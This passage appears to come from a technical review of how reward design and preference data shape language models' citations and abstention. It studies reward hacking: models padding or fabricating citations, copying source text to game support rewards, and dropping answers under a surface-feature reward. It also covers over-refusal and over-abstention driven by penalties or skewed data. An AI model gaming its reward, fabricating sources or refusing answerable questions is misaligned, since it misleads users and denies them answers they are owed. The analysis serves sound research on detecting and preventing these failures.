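In the fourth experiment, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that used only surface features, which can be measured without checking whether a response is true. The four features were the number of citations, whether they followed a standard format, whether the author names looked plausible, and whether the journal or court names did. Naboulsi trained the model on Tülu 3 responses and then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 responses, each with one response from the base model and one from the final release. It ranked the final release's response higher in 86% of pairs.

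To find out which feature was responsible, Naboulsi restricted the comparison to pairs with similar numbers of citations. The preference fell to 79% when the two responses differed by at most one citation, and to 52%, almost chance, when they had the same number. Naboulsi concludes that the scorer rewarded the number of citations rather than a scholarly appearance.

Quantity accounts for most of the 86%, but this test is weak evidence about the other features. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's responses contained a citation, so in most of the 904 pairs with equal counts, neither response cited anything. The scorer had no citations to compare in those pairs, and 856 of the 904 ended in a tie. It preferred the final release in 38 of the other 48. Format and plausible names could therefore still matter when both responses contain citations.

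The scorer also seems to have learned from the difference between base and post-trained responses, without human votes. If so, the 86% shows that counting citations is enough to favour the models that fabricate more, but not that people's preferences would do the same. The votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected are better evidence for that, although they concern different models and don't show what training on the votes would do.

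### Whether rewards caused the fake citations

Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven". One difficulty is that more than half of the increase appeared after training on example responses, before any training on preferences. No reward model scores the output at that stage, so a preference for citation-heavy answers can have had at most an indirect effect, for instance if the examples came from models that had been trained on preferences. Preference training added another 12 to 16 percentage points in each family. It also increased the average number of citations per response by more than half, as one would expect if the preference pairs favoured citations. But it may also have encouraged longer or more detailed answers, and the comparison between stages can't separate these effects.

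The main registered prediction also failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most on obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. With twelve checkpoints, each stage of training raised the odds of fabrication 1.09 times as much for obscure works as for well-known ones, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21. That design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Using fifteen checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, but the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction.

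This result is evidence against the idea that models learn to fabricate citations specifically where a fake is most tempting. It is weaker evidence against a simpler kind of reward hacking. If the reward increases with every citation, whether or not the citation helps, a policy should cite more on all kinds of questions, and fabrication should rise broadly, as it did. But many other explanations also predict a broad rise.

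The most obvious explanation is instruction-following. A model that has learned to do what users ask, but can't look anything up, will invent two citations when someone asks for two. Results for the different kinds of question fit this explanation well. Across all checkpoints, asking for citations raised fabrication on well-known works from 16% to 45%, perhaps because many models could recall one relevant source but not a second. Telling models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication on obscure works from 29% to 8%. In both cases the models may have been following the prompt. Instruction-following explains less well why post-trained checkpoints fabricated in 34% of responses when nobody had asked for citations, although a question about a particular paper or court case may lead a model to cite something anyway.

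Naboulsi counts a response as fabricated if it contains at least one fake citation, which adds to the effect of asking for more citations. If each citation has an independent 40% chance of being fake, a response with one citation has a 40% chance of containing a fake, and a response with two has a 64% chance. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, the difference in how base and post-trained models reacted to the request shrank from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. A good part of the effect therefore comes from models giving more citations, whether because a reward favoured them or because the user asked.

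A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the fake citations either. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B to separate its real citations from its fake ones. Given one of each from questions not used in its training, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% of the time. This suggests that training could use information already in the model's activations, though it doesn't show that the model knows which citations are fake.

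Testing whether the reward is responsible requires changing the reward while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could take copies of one model that has already learned from example responses and train them on the same prompts with different reward models. One reward model would be based on ordinary votes, and another on the same votes after removing the effect of citation count. A third would also check that every cited work exists. If the reward causes fabrication, the copies trained on ordinary votes should fabricate more than those trained on the adjusted votes, even when nobody asks for citations. If instruction-following is the whole explanation, the two groups should fabricate about equally often. Each reward model would need several training runs to distinguish its effect from chance differences between runs.

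Training directly on citation count, which the next section covers, can show that rewarding the count leads to padding, but not that ordinary preference data contain such a reward. Because so much of the increase appeared before preference training, the experiment should also vary the example responses, for instance by comparing a set with unchecked citations to one in which someone has verified every citation.

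## What a model learns when citations are paid for, and how to pay for support instead

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based only on surface features: how many cases and statutes a response cited, how many legal terms it used and how long it was. It did not depend on whether the answer was right, or even on whether the response gave one.

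### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

The reward for a response $y$ was

$$r(y) = 1.0\,\tilde{c}(y) + 0.7\,\tilde{l}(y) + 0.3\,\tilde{w}(y)$$

where $c$, $l$ and $w$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words. The tilde means that Sahoo and Shenk subtracted the untrained model's average from each number, divided by its standard deviation and limited the result to between −3 and 3. The untrained model averaged 108 words with a standard deviation of about 67. An extra 67 words therefore earned 0.3, and length stopped earning anything at about 308 words.

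They trained the model with GRPO on 476 questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and tested it on 320 others. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and counted any response without that line as wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
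| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Missing answers account for the whole drop in accuracy. It's hard to tell whether the model also got better or worse at law, because the 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, the share of answers that were right fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the model gave only five answers after training, and one was right. The untrained model was barely better than chance, so it had little legal skill to lose.

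Citations rose more than tenfold, but the trained model still averaged less than one per response. Response length changed far more relative to its usual variation, even though it had the smallest weight in the reward. This is probably because the model could lengthen any response but rarely cited anything at first, so GRPO had few citations to reinforce. Sahoo and Shenk ran the training once, with all three features in the reward, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of rewarding citations.

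Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested surface features one at a time. They rewarded Qwen3-4B for quality, as judged by a language model, and added a bonus of 0.5 for one feature, such as specific words, self-praise or a particular format. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy learned to earn the bonus while the quality score fell or stalled. On an instruction-following dataset, this began at about step 116 for specific words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. Policies tended to exploit a feature sooner if it already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. Citations weren't among the features tested, but good answers often contain them, so a policy would probably learn to exploit a citation bonus quickly.

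### Whether leaving out the answer was the best response

Sahoo and Shenk argue that the trained model was responding optimally to its reward. They assume that citations, jargon and length don't depend on whether a response contains an answer. From this they conclude that a policy that never answers earns at least as much as any policy with the same surface features, and more than one that sometimes gives short, direct answers.

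The first part is true but weak. The reward ignores the answer, so two responses with the same surface features get the same reward. Never answering is therefore one of the best policies, but so is writing the same essay and adding "Answer: Yes". If there is room for them, those two words even add about 0.009 to the reward.

The claim about short answers depends on their length. The proof compares the trained model's 193-word average with a one-word answer, but the untrained model answered 90% of the questions in responses that averaged 107 words. If responses with answers tend to be shorter, length depends on whether a response contains an answer, which the assumption rules out. The proposition therefore shows that this reward gives a model no reason to answer, but not that it favours a response without an answer over an equally long one with an answer.

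Sahoo and Shenk concede that a simpler explanation is also possible, that the model learned to write at length and the missing answers were a side effect. They limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the answer had to come last, so any response cut off at the limit lost it. The average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 over the second half, and reached exactly 256 at the end. In this experiment 256 tokens came to roughly 190 words, far short of the 308 at which extra length stopped raising the reward.

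Sahoo and Shenk can't yet separate this from a learned preference against answering, and they suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. That might not settle it. Responses cut off by the limit lost no reward, so the model may have stopped learning where to end. Asking for the answer first would be a cleaner test. Neither explanation involves abstention in the sense used here, because nothing suggests that the model left out answers it was unsure of.

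They propose adding a reward of more than about 2 for correct answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0, so with a smaller reward a short, correct response would still score lower than a long, empty one. They also recommend putting the answer first and capping the length reward at a length below the response limit.

### Three diagnostics and where they fail

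Sahoo and Shenk also designed three measures to detect this kind of failure before deployment, and they acknowledge the weaknesses of the first two.

The Confidence Theater Score combines citations, jargon and length into a number between 0 and 1 meant to indicate how lawyerly a response looks. In practice it measures length, because adding one citation raises it about as much as adding 1.6 words. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training, and by the end nearly every response was close to the maximum. A score built from the same features as the reward will rise whenever training succeeds on that reward, so it adds little to the reward curve.

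The Citation Plausibility Rate checks the form of each citation. A reference to a law report passes if the report is on a list and the volume, page and year fall within plausible ranges. A case name passes if each party's name has at least three letters. In an earlier abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, Sahoo and Shenk called 89.3% of the trained model's citations structurally implausible. The full paper reports instead that all 12 case names extracted from the 84 test responses passed.

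The two versions differ because the measure gives responses without citations a score of 0. The average over the 84 responses was 0.107, which is what 9 responses with valid citations and 75 with none would produce. Those 75 are 89.3% of the total, so the earlier figure almost certainly counted missing citations as implausible ones. Passing the check is weak evidence that a case is real, and only a search of a case database can confirm it. One name that passed was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Another was "Shoe v. Washington", probably a real case whose name the extraction program had shortened.

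The Regret Gap compares the training reward with a "true" reward, which is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. If the smoothed training reward has changed by $\Delta_p$ since the start of training and the smoothed true reward by $\Delta_t$, the gap is

$$\mathrm{RG} = \Delta_p - \alpha\,\Delta_t$$

The constant $\alpha$ comes from the first tenth of training, when the two rewards are supposed to rise together. But in this run, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

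The true reward also barely reflects the failure. Before training, the model got 50% of the 320 questions right and 40% wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035. The Regret Gap reached about 1.1, but mainly because the training reward rose, and that reward would have risen about as much if the model had kept answering as before. Tracking the share of responses with an answer would have been simpler and much more informative.

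### Citation precision and recall

Sahoo and Shenk suggest counting only citations that appear in a case-law database. That would remove the reward for invented cases, but a real case with no bearing on the claim would still earn full credit. To avoid this, the reward has to depend on whether each source supports the claim it is cited for.

The standard measures come from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They split a response into statements, and a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another checks each statement against the passages it cites. Let $\phi(C, s) = 1$ if the passages $C$ together support the statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ statements $s_i$ with citations $C_i$,

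$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(C_i, s_i)$$

so recall is the share of statements that have full support. Precision is the share of citations that contribute to it. A citation $c$ counts as precise if $\phi(C_i, s_i) = 1$ and at least one of these is true:

- $c$ supports the statement by itself;
- the other citations no longer support the statement without $c$.

Developers often combine the two into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

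Suppose a model makes four claims about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge: it opened in July 1940, it collapsed that November, the wind was blowing at about 40 miles per hour, and a replacement opened in 1950. The first four answers in the table make all four claims but cite different sources. The last answer makes only the first claim.

| Answer | Citation count | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
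| Lean: one supporting source for each of three claims | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Padded: the same three, plus five that support nothing | 8 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Repetitive: three supporting sources for each of three claims | 9 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Sparse: one supporting source for one claim | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Short: one claim with one supporting source | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

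Rewarding citation count scores the padded answer above the lean one. Rewarding precision reverses that order, but it also gives full marks to the sparse answer, which cites only its safest claim. Combining precision with recall scores the lean answer above the other two.

F1 still has two gaps. The repetitive answer scores the same as the lean one, because Gao and colleagues deliberately don't require the smallest possible set of citations. The short answer scores highest, because precision and recall cover only the claims a response makes, not the ones the user needed. Gao and colleagues noticed a version of this problem, in which copying the top search result and citing it gets nearly perfect citation scores. Their benchmark detects this with separate measures of fluency and correctness, which a reward would also need in some form.

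Precision can also be too strict. *ALiiCE*, an alternative benchmark from 2024, gives an example in which one source supports a whole sentence and another supports only half of it. The paper points out that the partial source gets no credit, although citing it is reasonable.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained LLaMA-2-7B with a reward of 0.2 for each key fact, supported sentence and relevant citation, and a penalty of 0.2 for each failure. To see what each part contributed, they trained versions on only some of the rewards by having the model imitate its own best-scoring responses. When they rewarded only key facts, citation recall on one set of factual questions was 49.5%, compared with 77.7% under the full reward. When they rewarded only citations, the model found fewer of the right answers to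 questions that asked for a list, and its score fell from 17.5% to 12.6%.

Their full method, which added reinforcement learning, improved citations without much loss of correctness, but it didn't eliminate padding. Citations to irrelevant passages made up about a third of the citation errors in 30 responses they inspected. The reward is also summed over citations, not averaged, so each extra supporting source adds 0.2. In the bridge example, the repetitive answer would receive 1.8 for its citations and the lean one 0.6.

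### Checking the source and the claim

A reward for support must first check that the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even models with web search fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. Measures of support that assume the source exists will therefore make a model look more reliable than it is.

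Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, use three checks on each citation. A program tests whether the link opens, and a language model then judges whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a response says that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The link works and the page covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so the citation fails the third check.

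One test set contained 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. The links worked in 98.4% of cases and 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4% supported their claims. A reward for relevance would therefore have rewarded at least 60.9% of the citations even though they didn't support their claims. The set was meant to be hard, so ordinary responses should do better.

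Leung and colleagues tested eight language models as judges, and their overall scores on support were too close to rank. But judges with similar scores differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. The study trained no policy on these judgements, but the direction of the errors should matter a great deal. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of unsupporting citations. If each accepted citation earns a reward of 1 and rejected ones carry no penalty, an unsupporting citation still earns 0.1 on average, and the policy should add as many as it can. If each rejected citation loses 0.5, the average falls to −0.35, and adding unsupporting citations lowers the total reward. With an overly strict judge, a policy would instead learn to leave out true claims that are hard to verify.

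Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained web search agents with a reward of this kind. They broke each question into single facts, and a judge model checked whether the response established each one, whether the cited pages supported it and whether it connected to the final answer. The judge saw only text that the agent had retrieved, so an invented address couldn't support anything. With $O = 1$ for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $S$ for the share of facts that passed (scaled by the best in the group), the reward was

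$$R = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,O\,S$$

A wrong answer received no reward, however well the agent cited it. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way got 17.9% right, compared with 16.0% for one trained only on correct answers. When each agent could handle twice as much text, the figures were 24.8% and 18.9%. These results measure accuracy but don't show whether the agent cited more than it needed to.

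Rewarding correct answers alone doesn't seem to improve citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with their original models, measuring how often each cited a source for a sentence it hadn't drawn from that source. Across 12 comparisons, no agent did this significantly less than its original model, and one did it more, by 3.0 percentage points on one dataset. Checking whether the source supports the sentence could miss these citations, because the two may happen to agree.

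### How models game a reward for support

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They gave models a question with retrieved passages and rewarded the share of answer sentences that the passages supported. This reward is close to citation recall but doesn't require citations.

A sentence copied from a passage almost always has that passage's support. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and original sentences that have support, the reward is

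$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If 95% of copied sentences and 80% of original ones are supported, raising the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% raises the reward from 0.86 to 0.905, even though the model's own writing is no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, then tried a KL penalty and a penalty for copying, both standard defences. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone would support it, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

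| Training | Reward | Words copied (%) | Answer length (words) | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Correct answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO produced answers close to the short one in the bridge example, about a sentence long and mostly copied. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty made the model decline almost two thirds of the questions. A reward for evidence can therefore cause over-abstention even when it gives no points for "I don't know", because a response that makes no claims cannot be contradicted.

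Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) mention the same trick in *DR Tulu*, which describes training an 8-billion-parameter research agent. A policy can maximise citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word. To counter this, they had a language model read the agent's responses during training and write new scoring criteria, including negative ones for tricks it found. The agent's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6. A separate citation reward apparently contributed little to the gain, since continuing one run with and without it gave comparable results.

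Pham and colleagues changed the reward itself. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- less than half of it consists of word-for-word runs of five or more words from the passages;
- the question alone doesn't support it;
- the passages do support it.

The new scheme also compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group of sampled answers. GRPO normally gives a whole answer one advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer is reinforced as much as a good one. Under the new scheme, a sentence that fails any test always gets the lowest advantage in the group.

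Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of the models' original sentences by a median of 38%, and answers contained 46% more supported original sentences. Human annotators found 24.8% of the sentences in one model's answers unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell in every combination of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the details of a support reward matter, although the largest model had 9 billion parameters and most of the alternatives had only one training run each.

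This method discourages abstaining, because only supported claims earn credit and a justified refusal earns nothing. Qwen3.5-9B's average refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. The trained models answered some questions that the passages couldn't answer, and a judge model rated the original model's refusal better in those cases. A developer who also wants the model to abstain when the evidence is missing would need to combine this reward with one for abstaining.

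### Charging for surplus references

Many rewards for support still don't penalize surplus citations. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes a common reward that measures only how many of the required documents a response cites, so a policy could get full marks by citing every document it was given. Zhang, Lv and colleagues' judge pools the text of all the cited pages, so an extra page can add support but rarely takes any away. They count at most 20 addresses to stop agents from exploiting this, but they don't penalize useless pages within that limit.

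*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights F1 at 0.6 and a structural quality score at 0.4 in its citation reward, so a policy may raise part of its reward without finding better support. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write peer reviews, penalises responses with more than 3.5 citations per source. This discourages citing the same few papers repeatedly, but a model can avoid the penalty by citing more papers.

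A more direct approach is to penalize each citation that adds no support. F1 already does this for irrelevant sources, so the developer only needs to add a penalty for repetition. If every supporting source after the first lowers the score by 0.05, the repetitive answer about the bridge, which has six surplus sources, drops from 0.86 to 0.56, while the lean one stays at 0.86. As with the bonus for clarifying questions, an even smaller penalty would be enough under GRPO when the responses are otherwise equal.

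The penalty for redundant citations should depend on the claim. Gao and colleagues didn't penalise them, partly because readers may want several sources for critical claims, such as medical advice. The penalty could start with the second source for the date a bridge opened, and with the fourth for a drug dose.

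## Balancing the preference dataset

A developer who writes a reward by hand can choose how much to penalize an abstention, a question or a surplus citation. With a learned reward model, the preference pairs determine that penalty, often without anyone noticing. If most pairs favor the cautious response, the reward model can learn to give cautious responses extra points on every prompt.

### How skew becomes a bonus

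Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response abstains, and labellers chose the abstention in 800 of them. Take the crudest possible reward model, which uses only one fact about a response: whether it abstains. It gives every abstention a score of $b$ and every answer a score of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the abstention then wins with probability $e^b/(e^b+1)$. The best fit sets this to 80%, which gives

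$$b = \ln\frac{800}{200} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

This calculation doesn't depend on the prompt, so the bonus is the same for "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and a question nobody could answer. The bonus is also about ten times the 0.13 that was enough to outweigh the KL penalty in the earlier example.

If the abstention wins 500 of the 1,000 pairs, the bonus for abstaining is zero, but a reward model can still learn from the dataset when abstaining is better. Suppose half of the prompts are unanswerable, and abstention wins 90% of the pairs on those and 10% on answerable ones. (There are good reasons for the exceptions. For example, an abstention should beat a wrong answer to an answerable question.) A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt then learns a bonus of $\ln 9$, about 2.20, for abstaining on unanswerable prompts and an equal penalty for abstaining on answerable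 ones.

The labels in the skewed dataset may be just as good. If abstention still wins 90% of comparisons on unanswerable prompts and 10% on answerable ones, a mix of 875 unanswerable and 125 answerable prompts also gives exactly 800 wins for abstention. A reward model that always recognised unanswerable prompts would learn the same values from both datasets. Skew matters because real reward models recognise them only some of the time. The table adds a reward model that correctly classifies 70% of the prompts of each kind.

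| What the reward model can tell about the prompt | Bonus from 875 / 125 | Bonus from 500 / 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.39 | 0 |
| Looks answerable (70% reliable) | +0.85 | −0.66 |
| Looks unanswerable (70% reliable) | +1.77 | +0.66 |
| Is answerable (always right) | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Is unanswerable (always right) | +2.20 | +2.20 |

After training on the skewed data, the 70% model rewards abstaining even on prompts that it classifies as answerable. Classifying prompts more accurately would also improve its predictions less than it would on balanced data. Always preferring abstention already predicts 80% of the skewed labels, and perfect classification would predict 90%. On the balanced data, always preferring abstention predicts only 50%.

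Balancing removes the blanket bonus, but it can't make up for a reward model that is bad at detecting when caution is needed. If only 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, for example, 89% of the prompts that the 70% model classifies as unanswerable are answerable. The right bonus on those prompts would be about −1.47, but the model trained on balanced data gives +0.66.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that one of their earlier assistants often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies. They attributed this to their crowdworkers' labels, which had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. Their example concerns refusal rather than abstention, but a reward model can overgeneralise similarly from labels that reward either one.

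### Building matched pairs

To avoid a blanket bonus, the label should depend on whether caution is needed and on as little else as possible. A developer can get close to this in four steps:

1. For each prompt that calls for caution, write a near-identical one that doesn't, changing only the detail that matters.
2. Offer a cautious and a direct response to both prompts, so that the cautious one is chosen once and rejected once.
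3. Match the two responses in length, tone and format.
4. Count the pairs for each combination of prompt type and chosen response, separately for each subject and each source of data.

Here is one invented example for each behaviour.

| Request | Detail that changes | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much notice must the tenant give? | Lease text: "28 days' written notice" | "28 days, in writing." | "The lease gives no notice period." |
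| | Lease text: "written notice" | "The lease gives no notice period." | "28 days, in writing." |
| Free up some space on my laptop. | The old videos are also in a backup | Deletes the videos and lists them | Asks "Shall I delete these 40 videos?" |
| | The laptop holds the only copies | Asks "Shall I delete these 40 videos?" | Deletes the videos and lists them |
| When did the museum open? | The retrieved page gives the year as 1987 | "1987", with a link to the page | "1987, but I have no source for this." |
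| | The retrieved page gives no opening year | "1987, but I have no source for this." | "1987", with a link to the page |

Using the same two responses under both prompts has a useful mathematical consequence. A reward model that ignores the prompt gives the two responses the same gap $d$ both times, so its combined loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-d}) + \log(1+e^{d})$$

This is smallest at $d = 0$, so the reward model can't gain anything from preferring either response for its length, its tone or a phrase like "I have no source". In practice, models usually write new responses for each prompt, and then the developer has to match these features deliberately. To discourage padding with citations, the dataset also needs a second kind of pair, in which an answer with one supporting source beats the same answer with two more sources that add nothing.

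The fourth step matters because a dataset can be balanced overall and still contain a shortcut. Suppose abstention wins 450 of 500 pairs about medicine and 50 of 500 about geography. The overall bonus is zero, but the reward model can predict 90% of the labels from the subject alone, and would learn to favour abstention on any medical question. Giving rare pairs more weight can correct the totals, but doesn't help if the rare pairs all come from one subject.

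The edits can also reveal the label. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2024) built a multiple-choice test and made half the questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one. In one published example, the same wrong option appears twice, and a model trained on such data could learn to look for the repetition.

Some edits meant to make a question unanswerable also leave it answerable. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) had language models rewrite competition mathematics problems to have no solution, for example by deleting a condition. Two of them checked 300 samples by hand and accepted 87% of the rewrites by OpenAI's o3-mini and 67% of those by GPT-4o, but they report only moderate agreement between their judgements, even after discussing their differences. They used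 o3-mini for the final dataset, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), so roughly one in eight of its unanswerable problems may be faulty. Training on any that still have a solution rewards the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

### LegalRewardBench

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence while keeping the question the same. Their dataset, LegalRewardBench, starts from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with a passage that answers it. They built six sets of passages for every question. Three sets each contain the supporting passage and nine others. The other three leave out the supporting passage and everything else on its topic, so the question can't be answered from the documents.

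Four models with 14 to 744 billion parameters answered each question from each set, which produced 2,400 responses. A judge model labelled these, and a ranked rule then compared every two responses to the same question and passages. If the supporting passage is missing, an abstention beats an answer and nothing else counts. If it is present, the rule checks in order whether each response answers at all, is supported by the passages, is correct and is complete, and the first difference decides the comparison. Dropping ties left 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons.

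| Supporting passage | Chosen over rejected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Answer over abstention | 610 |
| Missing | Abstention over answer | 347 |
| Present | Better supported over less supported | 169 |
| Present | Correct over incorrect | 56 |
| Present | Complete over incomplete | 38 |

When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with labels from other judge models, 92% kept the same preference and 1% reversed it. No legal experts checked the labels, although experts had written the questions and reference answers.

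These counts are skewed against abstention. Abstention wins 347 of the 957 pairs that contain exactly one abstention, so the crude reward model from earlier would learn a bonus for abstaining of $\ln(347/610)$, or −0.56. A pair is kept only if two models behaved differently, so the skew depends on which mistakes the four models happened to make.

The choice of replacement passages also affects how useful the data is for training. The models abstained correctly 95% of the time when the passages were random, but about 74% of the time when a search had picked passages related to the question. A pair requires at least one model to respond incorrectly, so random passages can account for at most 60 of the 347 pairs in which abstention is the preferred response, and most of those pairs came from related passages.

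Having too few pairs of one type is also a problem. The training portion has 715 pairs about whether to answer and only 31 about completeness. When Franzone and colleagues reviewed 40 errors by their best model on a general benchmark, 55% were about completeness, which they attribute to this imbalance.

The ranked rule also places "the context is insufficient" above a correct answer from memory when the supporting passage is missing. That makes sense for a legal tool that must rely on its documents, but a general assistant trained on such pairs might learn to decline questions it could have answered correctly without documents.

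### What the length balancing changed

Franzone and colleagues trained several models on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly so that chosen responses become more probable relative to rejected ones. They then used the trained model to score each response by the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it.

This kind of score favours short text, because every extra token lowers the total. In the raw pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100. If each token contributes −0.5, the abstention scores −5.5 and the answer −50, whatever the passages contain. On the legal test, Franzone and colleagues divided the score by the response's length to reduce this effect, but DPO trains on the total.

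They also rewrote the short responses to make them longer and compared the results for two models. The general pairs in the table come from ContextualJudgeBench, a dataset about using retrieved documents in other subjects.

| Training pairs | Ministral-8B accuracy (%) | Gemma 2-2B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| Raw legal | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| General | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| General and raw legal | 66.0 | 65.7 |
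| Length-balanced legal | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| General and length-balanced legal | 84.9 | 81.4 |

Accuracy here is the share of 280 held-out pairs in which the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. With so few pairs, the gain from the raw legal pairs could be chance, and so could the last 3 points from adding general pairs. The jump of about 20 points after length balancing is much too large to be chance.

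The jump is harder to interpret because Franzone and colleagues rewrote the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so the test's format matched the training data only for the models trained on rewritten pairs. On the general benchmark, which they did not rewrite, length balancing brought no gain. Ministral-8B scored 73.7% after training on the general and raw legal pairs, and averaged 72.0% over three runs when the length-balanced legal pairs replaced the raw ones.

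The rewriting also changed what the scorer learns from some of the pairs. When a short abstention was the chosen response, Ministral-8B wrote a fuller one of two or three sentences, so the pair still rewards abstaining. When a short abstention was the rejected response, Ministral-8B had instructions to replace it with a confident answer from general knowledge and not to refuse. Those pairs originally trained the scorer to penalize abstaining when the evidence is there. After the rewrite, each contains two answers and no abstention.

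That affects up to half of the dataset. If the rewrite covered all 610 of these pairs, all 347 abstentions are now in preferred responses. By the earlier calculation, the bonus for abstaining then has no limit. The rewrite was meant to remove one shortcut, but it may have created another that is worse for over-abstention.

A scorer could do well on the rewritten test without checking any evidence. It could choose the abstention whenever there is one, and otherwise prefer the answer that refers to the passages, since the instructions for the replacement answers forbade citing them. This rule would be right on at most 242 of the 280 pairs (86%), close to the reported accuracy. Nothing shows that Ministral-8B learned this rule, but the test can't rule it out.

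Training on both sets doesn't seem to have given Ministral-8B a blanket preference for abstention. The general pairs include abstentions that should lose, and after training it ranked the right response higher in 93% of the general test pairs where the model should answer, up from 74%, and in 78% of those where the model should abstain, up from 30%. The trained scorer also improved from 54% to 70% on yes-or-no questions about US housing law, where length can't explain the gain, although two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points there.

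All of these results are about ranking pairs. Franzone and colleagues did not train a policy against their scorers, so we don't know whether such a policy would abstain more or less often, or at the right times.

The developer could keep the benefit of longer abstentions by lengthening the abstention in every pair, whether it wins or loses, and then using equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Length would then not predict which response wins, and the scorer would still train on pairs where the abstention loses because the passages contain the answer. The test set should include unedited pairs.

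### How many unanswerable questions to include

The mix also matters when developers skip the reward model and train the policy on a hand-written reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining on an unanswerable question earns $k$, abstaining on an answerable one loses $c$, and anything else earns 0. If a question is unanswerable with probability $u$, and the policy would get it right with probability $p$ if it is answerable, abstaining pays when

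$$\frac{u}{1-u} > \frac{p+c}{k}$$

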